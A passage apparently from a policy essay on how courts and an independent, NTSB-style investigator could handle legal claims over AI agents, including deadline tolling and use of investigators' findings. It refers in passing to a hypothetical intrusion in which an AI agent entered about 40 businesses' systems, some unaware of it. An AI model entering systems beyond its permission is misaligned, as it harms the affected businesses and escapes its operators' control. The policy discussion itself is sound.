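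A right to return to the ordinary courts would prevent many gaps, but only if the filing deadline hasn't passed. Federal courts can already transfer a misfiled case to the correct federal court as though the claimant had originally filed it there. They can't use that power to send cases to state courts, where most claims over AI agents would return. The statute would have to pause state deadlines while the special forum considered its jurisdiction. It should also stop the ordinary court from reconsidering the special forum's decision on jurisdiction, or a claimant could go back and forth between the two if each ruled that the other had jurisdiction.

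### An independent investigator

The AI court's main advantage in the invented intrusion was that it saved $300,000 on technical evidence. An independent investigator could save much of that money in any court. The National Transportation Safety Board does similar work after US plane crashes. It can demand records and it publishes its findings, but it doesn't decide who must pay.

OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion would examine. A public investigator could make that choice itself and could also notify victims who didn't know that an agent had entered their systems. No court can notify them until somebody sues.

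Congress would have to decide how claimants may use the results. In lawsuits over crash damages, it bars the safety board's official conclusions about the cause, partly so that companies will cooperate, but lawyers can generally use the investigators' factual reports. The same arrangement would suit AI agents. The 40 businesses could rely on a public timeline of the intrusion instead of each paying to reconstruct it. The developer could still dispute the timeline, and a jury would decide whether the developer had been careless.

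The investigator would itself be at risk of capture by developers, since many qualified people work for them or hope to. The safety board has this problem too, because it relies on manufacturers' engineers to explain their own aircraft. The investigator could limit the risk by publishing the logs it used, with private data removed, so that the victims' experts could check its account.
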